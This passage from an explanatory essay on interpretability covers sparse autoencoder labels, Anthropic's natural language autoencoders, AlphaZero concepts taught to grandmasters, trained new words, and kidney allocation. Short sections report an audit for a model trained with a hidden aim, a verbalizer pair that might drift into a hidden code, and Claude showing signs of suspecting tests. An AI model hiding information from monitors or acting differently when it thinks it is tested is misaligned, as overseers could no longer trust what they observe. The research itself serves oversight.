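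Training adjusts the grids and offsets to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the version that researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, have used. In symbols it is

loss = squared difference between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the feature values.

The squared difference penalizes inaccurate copies. The sum penalizes having many features active at once, and the number λ sets the strength of this second penalty. Researchers add the second penalty in the hope that a rarely active feature will stand for one thing.

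Real autoencoders are much larger. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies one for Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google. The autoencoder turns the 3,584 numbers in an activation from layer 31 into 16,384 feature values. Usually fewer than 1% of an autoencoder's feature values are above zero, which here means fewer than about 160.

### How a feature gets a label and a score

Training does not label the features, so a researcher works out what each one responds to by looking at its activating examples, the pieces of text in which its value is above zero. If a feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the researcher might call it "mathematics". If it is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", a better label is "spelling mistakes".

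Autoencoders have so many features that researchers usually use language models to label them. They run a large body of text through the model under study and record where each feature is active. A second language model receives a sample of the passages where a feature is active, often with the activating tokens marked, and writes a short description of the feature. A third receives the description and other passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The better its predictions, the higher the description's score.

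*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three ways to set that prediction task. In simulation, the scoring model estimates how strongly the feature responds to each token. In detection, it predicts only whether a passage contains an activating token. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the highlighted tokens are the activating ones. If the model classifies 18 of 20 passages correctly in a detection test, the label scores 0.9, while guessing would give about 0.5.

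A poor label can still score highly. The non-activating passages in these detection tests are usually random, so if a feature responds to one stock phrase in contracts, the label "legal writing" would still separate contracts from recipes and football reports very well. The labelling and scoring models may also make the same mistakes, since they learned from similar text. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B for both tasks, though they argue that a model has less room to favour its own labels when it sorts passages than when it gives an opinion of the labels.

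### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues built a visual tool, DECODE, to bring people back into this process. For each feature, it shows up to 20 activating examples, labels from three different language models, the phrases on which those labels agree, and the scores. Three researchers with one to three years' experience in the field each used it for about two hours. They sorted features into five categories, and a simple classifier extended their choices to the features they had not looked at.

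The table gives the number of features each expert put in each category by hand. The number in brackets is the total after the classifier had finished.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 41 (8,403) | 40 (7,567) | 61 (7,319) |
| No coherent pattern | 16 (7,123) | 20 (7,369) | 25 (7,613) |
| Label misses a pattern in spelling or form | 3 (70) | 6 (1,187) | 4 (820) |
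| Label misses a topic or context | 2 (731) | 3 (243) | 2 (590) |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 26 (57) | 16 (18) | 14 (42) |
| All categories | 88 (16,384) | 85 (16,384) | 106 (16,384) |

By these totals, 45 to 51% of the features are well explained, and 43 to 46% have no coherent pattern. But each expert gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 features, well under 1% of the total. The classifier categorised the rest without the passages or the labels. In the stages that judged single features, it used 11 summary numbers per feature, covering the scores, the agreement between labels and how the feature activates. The totals therefore rest almost entirely on automatic measurements, weighted to fit an expert's choices about a small sample.

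To check the results, one of the paper's authors went through the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The author did not see the experts' choices, but had help from Claude Opus 4.8, which suggested categories and gave reasons. This reference set reflects one person's reading of the categories, and Kim and colleagues do not treat it as the truth.

They measured agreement with this set by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose an expert puts 10 features in a category, the reference set has 12 there, and 6 are in both. The expert's precision is 6/10 and the recall is 6/12, and F1 combines the two:

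F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.55.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The experts' own choices scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the choices the classifier made for them scored 0.23 to 0.29.

That is poor agreement, although the test was harder than the average case. The tool had picked many of these features for the experts because they were ambiguous, and the two categories for flawed labels together had only 27 features in the reference set. Mistakes in those categories lower the macro-F1 without changing the overall shares much. Kim and colleagues think the totals are good enough to show that incoherent features are the main problem, since all three experts' sessions gave that result.

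The agreement between sessions is weaker support than it looks, because all three used the same scores and the same type of classifier. The tool also has a default cut-off below which a feature counts as not well explained, and Kim and colleagues set it at a level that roughly balances the two sides. An even split may therefore result partly from this default. The finer categories are clearly unreliable, since the count of labels that miss a spelling pattern ranges from 70 to 1,187 depending on the expert.

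Without human judgement, however, the scores were worse at identifying incoherent features. When Kim and colleagues classified features by applying cut-offs to the scores, 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set were classed as well explained and only 10% as incoherent. In their sessions, the experts identified 67 to 87% of the incoherent features. They were also stricter with the well-explained features, recognising 55 to 75% of them, against 84% for the scores alone. In a safety check that relies on labels, passing a meaningless feature is probably the worse mistake, and it happens often when the scores are used alone.

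"No coherent pattern" means only that an expert saw no pattern in a small sample of passages, and in the last stage the experts spent about a minute on each feature. Ophthalmologists had looked at retinas for far longer without seeing a difference between men's and women's. Some of the features in this category are presumably noise, but others may follow a pattern that people have no concept for, and the study's method could not separate the two.

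### The feature for "sta"

One expert compared two features with similar directions. Feature 13143 was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford". Feature 13256 was active only on "state", and the first feature seemed to cover every other word that begins with "sta".

Splitting spreads a single concept over several features. This can be useful, as when an autoencoder has separate features for algebra and geometry. In absorption, a general feature seems to follow a concept but fails to activate in some arbitrary cases, because a more specific feature activates instead. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for mathematics that does not activate on algebra because algebra has its own feature.

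Training produces such gaps because of the penalty in the loss. In the toy autoencoder, "state" had the activation (1, 1) and needed both features, so its feature values added up to 2. If feature B's direction changes to (0.71, 0.71), which still has length 1, and its value for "state" becomes 1.41, then feature B alone gives 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). If feature A's value becomes the first number of the activation minus the second, it is 1 − 0 = 1 for "station" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "state". The copies are as good as before, but the values for "state" now add up to 1.41 instead of 2. With λ at 0.1, the loss for that word falls from 0.20 to 0.14. A penalty on the number of active features would have the same effect, since "state" now activates one feature instead of two.

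The autoencoder has therefore improved by its own measure, and feature A now has an exception that no person would put in a definition. Someone labelling it from its examples would still write "words beginning with sta", because the missing word never appears in the examples. Kim and colleagues note that the labels of the two real features were individually accurate. The problem showed only when the expert compared the features' examples.

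The expert classed the pair as incoherent splitting, the paper's term for two features that divide a concept at an arbitrary boundary. Another expert might have disagreed, because "state" is a common word with its own meanings and could reasonably have its own feature. But it is odd that this leaves a gap in the other feature. Such a gap could be serious in a feature labelled "harmful requests". A company that used that feature as an alarm would miss any kind of harmful request that had a more specific feature, and could not tell this from the label.

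### Whether a label holds for new text

Tian and colleagues measured how common such gaps are. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a feature, asked it to write ten new passages of the same kind, and measured what share of these activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. Among 1,347 features of a smaller Gemma model whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about one in 16) activated on no more than half of their new passages, and 23 (about one in 59) on no more than a fifth.

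Most of the new passages that failed to activate a feature seem to have failed because the feature misses some of the text it should respond to, not because the passages were bad imitations. Human judges compared 62 of these passages with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the feature.

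Labels would probably have done worse. Tian and colleagues left them out because in early trials the new passages activated the features less often when the prompt included an automatic label. They think some labels are too general and imprecise. They also excluded rare features and those that need a long context, which removed 79% of the features sampled from the largest autoencoder, so the figures describe fairly common and simple ones. Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million.

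A feature can also be active where its label does not apply. The title of the paper by Ronge and colleagues refers to such a case, a "coffee" feature that also activates on coffins. The two words are unrelated in meaning but share their first four letters, so the feature may partly follow spelling. "Coffee" would still be a natural label if most of the examples were about coffee.

Ronge and colleagues propose that a feature should meet two conditions before anyone treats it as a human concept. It should activate reliably when the concept appears in the input, and changing it should change the concept's role in the output. Researchers test the second condition by steering, or setting a feature's value by hand while the model is running. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, Claude 3 Sonnet normally answered "Walk" when asked how to get to a nearby shop. With the "transit infrastructure" feature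 set to five times its usual maximum, it answered "Walk across the bridge".

Ronge and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on an open model, Llama 3.1. Basic steering worked, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They recommend that researchers focus less on interpreting features and more on predicting and controlling what a model does. Their evidence comes from a different model than Anthropic's, and a few striking failures do not show how often labels fail. A safety team would need to know that rate before relying on labels, because it rarely knows in advance which ones it will need.

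### Whether retraining gives the same features

If features are real parts of a language model, a second autoencoder for the same layer should find them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared autoencoders trained on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million.

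The comparison matches each feature in the smaller run with one in the reference so that total similarity is as high as possible. It does this separately for the encoder and the decoder. A feature counts as recovered only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities exceed 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. With one common design on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of features were recovered at 5 million tokens and 28.9% at 50 million. With the simpler design described above, the share rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

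Many of the other features had a recognisable partner, but their directions had shifted. In one such pair, the automatic label described medical topics such as cancer in the smaller run, but mathematical expressions and code in the reference. In a closely matched pair, the labels were nearly the same, and both described comparative words such as those that come before "than". The smaller runs often reproduced activations almost as well as the reference did, so accurate reproduction does not show that the features are the same.

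Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data, so their results don't show what happens when only the random starting numbers change. They cite an earlier study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders that started from different random numbers learned substantially different features from the same data. They also cite work suggesting that the unstable features contribute little to the copy and that groups of them span much the same part of the space each time. Similarly, any position on a map can be described using north and east or using north-east and south-east, and neither pair is more real than the other. If this is right, some labels apply only to the axes that one training run produced, and a team that retrains its autoencoder would have to label those features again.

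### Features without a phrase

Paulo and Belrose question the test used so far, which is whether a short description fits a feature. They count a feature as interpretable if people can tell passages that activate it from passages that don't, even if they can't describe it. They showed people five passages, four of which activated a feature, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. For a third of the features, they were right more than 80% of the time.

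The pathologists and the untrained participants in the medical studies also learned partly from examples, so people can plausibly recognise more features than they can describe. But this evidence is slight, because the language model was very small, with 135 million parameters, and the only people who took the test were Paulo and Belrose. They also mention that they had earlier tried replacing a model's real feature values with values predicted from labels. If the labels captured the features well, the model should have kept working almost normally, but the results were mostly negative.

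Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, doubt that every feature has a subject. They calculated from the model's parameters which words each feature makes more likely, rather than collecting passages. One feature, for instance, promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". They called a feature semantic if its top words were alike in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few words. On average across layers, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B met this definition.

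These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, and the test covers only single words, so a feature that tracks the tone of a paragraph would fail it. The figures therefore don't contradict the experts' 45 to 51%. The test does track a real difference in effect. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, switching off a semantic feature changed the score of its top word more than switching off a similar-sized feature that had failed the test. A feature that fails may still have a function, such as changing which earlier words the next layer draws on. A description of such a feature would have to name an operation inside the network, but the usual labelling procedure is designed only to identify a subject.

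### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method that doesn't need a list of features, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of a language model, one as a verbalizer and the other as a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation, h, and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a list of numbers, AR(z), which should match h. The loss is the average squared difference between h and AR(z), so the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its text lets the reconstructor copy h more accurately.

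Untrained copies produced nonsense, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read passages and list what a language model would be processing at the end of each one, and used these lists for the pair's initial training.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the copies) / (squared error from always guessing the average activation).

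The FVE works like R-squared in the colon study. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the head start, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the copies still have 30% of the error of a constant guess, so the text loses a good part of the activation.

The verbalizer's text can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the question had been translated but the answer had not. In a separate exercise, an AI agent had to discover the hidden aim of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12 to 15% of attempts when it used the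 new method and in under 3% when it did not.

### Invented details

The verbalizer's text also contains false statements. When the model was completing a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, the text quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined such inventions by having another model check each statement against the input. Statements about the general theme were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and most of the false ones were related to the subject. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the copies improved. The team advises people to read the text for its themes and to confirm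 anything important by other means.

These checks work only for statements about the input, which anyone can look up. Safety teams are most interested in statements about the model's internal state, such as that it treats a situation as a test, and there is no passage to check those against. Those statements also don't count as the model's own account of itself, because the verbalizer is a separately trained copy of the model.

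### What the text means to the pair

It is tempting to think that text must be accurate if it allows a good reconstruction. But suppose a verbalizer and a reconstructor make perfect copies using ordinary English. Change the verbalizer so that it writes "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and "rabbit" wherever it would have written "mouse". Then change the reconstructor so that it swaps the two words back before it does anything else. Every copy is exactly as good as before, and a person who reads the text now has the wrong animal. Any reversible code c works the same way, because

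AR(c⁻¹(c(z))) = AR(z),

where c⁻¹ undoes the code. The reconstruction error is identical for all such codes, so it can't show which of them the pair is using.

In early experiments without the head start, some pairs gradually began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction goal doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. They rely instead on the head start and on a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier way of writing, and they think enough further training would probably produce a hidden code anyway.

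They looked for such a code in their finished pairs by changing the text in ways that keep its meaning for a person. Reordering the points, paraphrasing them and translating them into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on word order or exact wording. In another test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes throughout the text for the carrot rhyme, then used the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time, often ending in "mouse" or "house". The reconstructor's use of those words therefore overlaps with ours, at least in this example.

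A looser mismatch could survive all of these tests. Suppose the pair has come to use the name of a Korean king to convey "Korean court history". The name would still convey this after translation into French, and it would help the reconstructor, but a person would think the passage mentions the king. One result is consistent with this. When the team deleted single statements from the text, deleting true ones made the copies worse by the largest amount, but deleting false statements related to the subject did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. The differences were noisy in individual cases, but they suggest that a detail can inform the reconstructor even if it is false as a person would read it.

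Numbers taken from the text need the same caution. Anthropic reports signs that Claude treated the situation as a test in 26% of problems from a widely used coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such figures stayed level or fell when Claude rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. The figures also rose or fell as expected when the team pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, so they are useful for comparing one test with another. But the team counted a conversation if even one of 50 sampled tokens produced a text suggesting that Claude suspected a test, so the percentage depends on how many tokens are sampled. A safety team would be wrong to read 26% as the model's estimate of the chance that it was being tested.

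## Chess: teaching grandmasters ideas that have no word

Automatic labelling requires a short description of each feature, so it works badly for patterns that have none. A team working mainly at Google DeepMind tried using examples instead of descriptions. They looked for directions inside a chess program, collected positions that illustrated each one, and showed these positions to some of the strongest players in the world.

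AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the program's activations, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that the program has and people lack. Chess suits this search because players have named many ideas over centuries, and there is a good measure of playing strength.

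### Finding the direction behind a plan

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, and ends with a preferred line of play and many lines it explored and rejected.

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept lies behind the preference for one line over another, and that this concept corresponds to a direction, v, in the space of activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ its activation after t moves of a worse one. The computer finds the v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

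v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The preferred line must therefore score at least as high along the direction as the worse line at every step. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum small pushes most of the numbers in v to zero, which removes whatever is irrelevant to the comparison. This is a convex optimisation problem, so the computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better only than its near neighbours.

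Here is an invented example with two steps and three numbers per activation.

| Step | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |

A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose the preferred line must lead by at least 1. The direction (0.5, 0, 0) gives a lead of 1 at both steps, and its absolute values add up to 0.5. The direction (0.5, 0, −1) gives leads of 1 and 2, but its absolute values add up to 1.5, so the computer chooses the first direction for its smaller total.

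One of the layers the team used has 16,384 numbers, and a few moves of chess provide few comparisons, so many directions will fit any one pair of lines. The team narrowed the choice by comparing the preferred line with several worse ones that branched off at different points. The longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also tests the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In positions not used to find the direction, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 92% for a set of strategic themes, but only 76% for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program.

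### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

Many of the directions represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. To remove them, the team first tested whether another network could learn each concept from examples. They collected prototypes, positions where the inequalities hold for a given direction. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the finished program's move probabilities on some prototypes, then tested it on others.

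To check whether any lessons from a stronger player would help as much, the team also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the directions.

The novelty test compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess. The team ran 17,184 positions from each source through the network and worked out the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then measured how well a given number of these directions, k, could rebuild v:

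novelty = squared error using human games − squared error using AlphaZero's games.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and k is 1. If the main direction in the human games is (1, 0, 0), it can reproduce the 0.6 but not the 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. If the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1, 0), the error is 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty is the difference, 0.28. The team kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Of 1,000 candidate directions, about 17 would pass both tests.

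The novelty test compares what happens in games, which doesn't fully reflect what players know. A grandmaster may understand a slow, risky plan but avoid it because a tired player is likely to make a mistake. Such a plan would be rare in human games, so the test could wrongly classify it as new.

### A queen that retreats

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's poorly protected king. Most strong players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook, but Black's defence holds. AlphaZero's move takes the queen back to White's edge of the board, as the first step in moving the pieces over to the other side. This reduces the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but by AlphaZero's calculations, this plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The grandmaster given this position chose the capture.

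Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that such labels oversimplify. A player who followed the phrase as advice would lose games, because a strong attack is usually worth continuing. The valuable part is knowing when to abandon the attack, which depends on details of the position that the phrase leaves out. Players have words for attacking, regrouping and switching sides, but none for the kind of position in which abandoning a promising attack is right.

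### The study with four grandmasters

The four players thanked in the preprint were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title. Each player worked on three or four concepts over three phases, with four positions per concept in each phase. In phase 1 they chose a move in every position. In phase 2 they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations. In phase 3 they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. They never received a name or description for any concept. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

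| Grandmaster | Correct in phase 1 | Correct in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players called the ideas "clever" and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". One called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The scores may slightly understate what they learned, because in phase 3 they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but played something else.

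Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Each change is a whole number of positions, and eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 positions can't give a standard error below about 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is still probably real, since it is nearly three times 0.3, but its size is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

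The study also had no control group for the players, although it compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions. After a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might simply distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already routinely look for non-obvious ideas. Recruiting another four world champions as a control group would be hard, but the team could have added positions from untaught concepts to phase 3. If the players had improved equally on those, the specific lessons would not have caused the improvement.

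Scoring answers against AlphaZero's move also assumes that its move is the one to learn. In one equal endgame, AlphaZero's move forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster called it the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent the chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's calculations assume an equally strong opponent, so they gave no reason to prefer a difficult draw to an easy one. A player who rejects its move here has a different aim and may understand the position just as well.

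### Whether the players learned AlphaZero's concept

One player went from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on a concept illustrated by two different training positions. In the first, the player moved a bishop straight to a good square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first attacked, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. In the second position, AlphaZero's plan was to improve the queen's position and later push a pawn that shielded its own king.

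Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the other side's. They concede that it isn't obvious exactly what the two examples have in common. The player may have used a rule of their own, such as "restrict the opponent before attacking", to find the two correct moves in phase 3. The toy feature in section 1 was ambiguous in the same way.

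The test used only positions where the concept applied, so it could not separate these possibilities. Someone who applied the concept far too widely would have lost no marks. In the test for the tumour adipose feature, half of the squares did not contain the feature, so people had to reject as well as accept. A similar chess test would include positions that look right for the plan but where AlphaZero's calculations go against it.

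After seeing the bishop manoeuvre, the grandmaster explained that the provoked pawn would give White's pawns a target to attack. This is a good reason for the move and suggests the grandmaster had done more than memorise it, but it doesn't establish that the direction in the network tracks the same thing. As with the colon feature, people can use the idea without knowing whether it does. But a player who prepares for a match with the program's help also needs to predict where its plans will differ from their own, and for that the two concepts have to match.

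### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will resemble existing ideas, so a truly new concept may need a new term. They avoided this problem by teaching with puzzles. Hewitt and colleagues argue instead for coining shared new words, as discussed in section 1. They note that chess players already coin words such as "fork" and "pin" through shared games and discussion, and that without these words their conversations would be very long.

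Hewitt and colleagues argue for new words, even though a long description in existing words may always be able to express the same concept. They ask the reader to imagine describing a house each time instead of saying "house". A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

They teach a language model a new word by adding one token to its vocabulary. The model stores an embedding for every token, and the new one, w, gets its own embedding, E_w. The team writes prompts, x, that contain the new word, and pairs each prompt with a chosen answer, y_c, and a rejected one, y_r. Training then finds

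the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r),

where the loss L is lower when the model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. All the other numbers in the model stay fixed. A prompt without the new word therefore gets exactly the same treatment as before, which is not true of ordinary retraining.

In the length experiment, the prompts asked Google's Gemma model to "ensure" that an answer had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. Gemma's answers to the test questions never fell within either range. When the trained token replaced the word "ensure", many more answers fell within the requested range.

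For the diversity experiment, a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different answers to each question, and the new word's training rewarded each answer over the one before it. In the test, Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of success was only about 20%, close to the two-in-nine chance that the number was 5 or 7. Random guessing would succeed 69% of the time within ten guesses. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied far more and its chance of success rose steeply.

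People use these two words to tell the machine what they want. A smaller experiment went in the other direction and created a word for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. The team had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the best and worst. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma gave answers that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. In one of the "extremely not" good answers, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, saying it might be unsafe. A person can learn something about Gemma's ratings by reading these answers, but the word only helped to produce them.

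### Models that describe their own new words

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked whether a model could explain such a word. They trained seven new words for a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to produce effects such as short answers, flattery or wrong answers. For each word they measured the share of the gap it closed between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples:

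share = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The team then asked Gemma a series of questions about each word, though its training had included no descriptions of the words, and another model condensed the answers into an instruction. They tested each instruction by putting it into the prompt in place of the word and measuring the effect, which they call plug-in evaluation. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, while Gemma's best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

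Some of these synonyms would puzzle a person. In an early trial, one of Gemma's suggestions for a word that produced one-sentence answers was "lack". When the team asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. It worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash too, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls such a word a machine-only synonym, because it changes models' behaviour in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that a model asked about a new word sometimes made up further new words in reply.

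### Words that steer without being understood

A word can therefore control a model even if people learn nothing from it. Plug-in evaluation doesn't solve this problem, because it too measures only the effect on the model. The instruction for the wrong-answer word closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. But the instruction was to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a single random word or a string of characters. A person who read it would expect gibberish, whereas the concept in the training data was an incorrect answer. By contrast, the instruction for a word that made the model use "like" very often closed only 32% of the gap, although anyone could describe that habit in a few words.

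A trained token's embedding doesn't reliably reveal its meaning either. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that a token trained to produce French was closest to the word "French", with a similarity of about 0.5. A token trained to combine two instructions had no neighbour with a similarity above about 0.1, not even the word "and".

A trained token can also have a very different effect from the English word for the same trait. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the two on unchanged models, using pairs of answers, one of them reckless. On Qwen and Gemma, the English word multiplied the odds of the reckless answer by about 55 to 1.2 million. The trained token multiplied them by 2 to 5 on Qwen and had no effect on Gemma. On OLMo, the difference disappeared because any one-word prompt had much the same effect. Someone who read the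 token as a synonym for the English word would badly misjudge its effect on Qwen and Gemma.

Hewitt and colleagues concede in their original proposal that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They see some value in a new word's strangeness, because it reminds people that the concept is probably unlike any of their own. A familiar label, such as "animal" in section 1, doesn't have this benefit. This is a fair argument for new names, but people still have to work out what the names mean.

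To find out whether people understand a new word, researchers could show them answers written with and without it and ask them to sort new ones. One candidate is a word that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the word, compared with 28% when it had only examples in the prompt. The team describes the concept as very complex and tested it only on models.

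## Kidney allocation: turning one person's moral judgement into a formula

Even when a person and a machine can describe a case to each other, someone still has to tell the machine what to aim for. Kidney exchanges have this problem. Many patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. In an exchange, such patients swap donors. The best set of swaps is hard to find by hand, so exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use an algorithm. In its simplest form, it looks for the set that allows the most transplants.

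That aim can leave ties. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The type A patient can swap with either of them but not both, so two people get kidneys and one type B patient keeps waiting. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues point out that the standard algorithm may choose either type B patient, depending on details of the software. They wanted to see whether people's moral judgements could settle such ties instead.

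The team first asked 100 people online which attributes a kidney policy should and should not take into account. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions, although the instructions had used it as an example. Health habits such as drinking had 53, general health had 44, and having dependants had 18. The team gave each of the top three attributes two possible values, which made eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose which patient in each pair should get the only kidney.

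### From choices to scores

The team converted the 8,092 answers into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns choices between pairs into one score per option. If A and B have the scores a and b, the probability that someone chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Freedman and colleagues report e^a instead of the score a, and set the highest value to 1.

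| Patient | Value of e^a |
|---|---|
| Aged 30, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 1.000 |
| Aged 30, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.103 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, otherwise healthy | 0.070 |
| Aged 30, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| Aged 70, rarely drank, skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| Aged 70, drank heavily, otherwise healthy | 0.011 |
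| Aged 70, drank heavily, skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model therefore predicts that people choosing between the top two patients will favour the one without cancer 81% of the time (1 / (1 + 0.236) ≈ 0.81). This doesn't mean that saving her is four times as important, and Freedman and colleagues warn against reading the numbers that way. They used the scores only to break ties, because they had not asked people whether, say, one favoured patient should come before two others.

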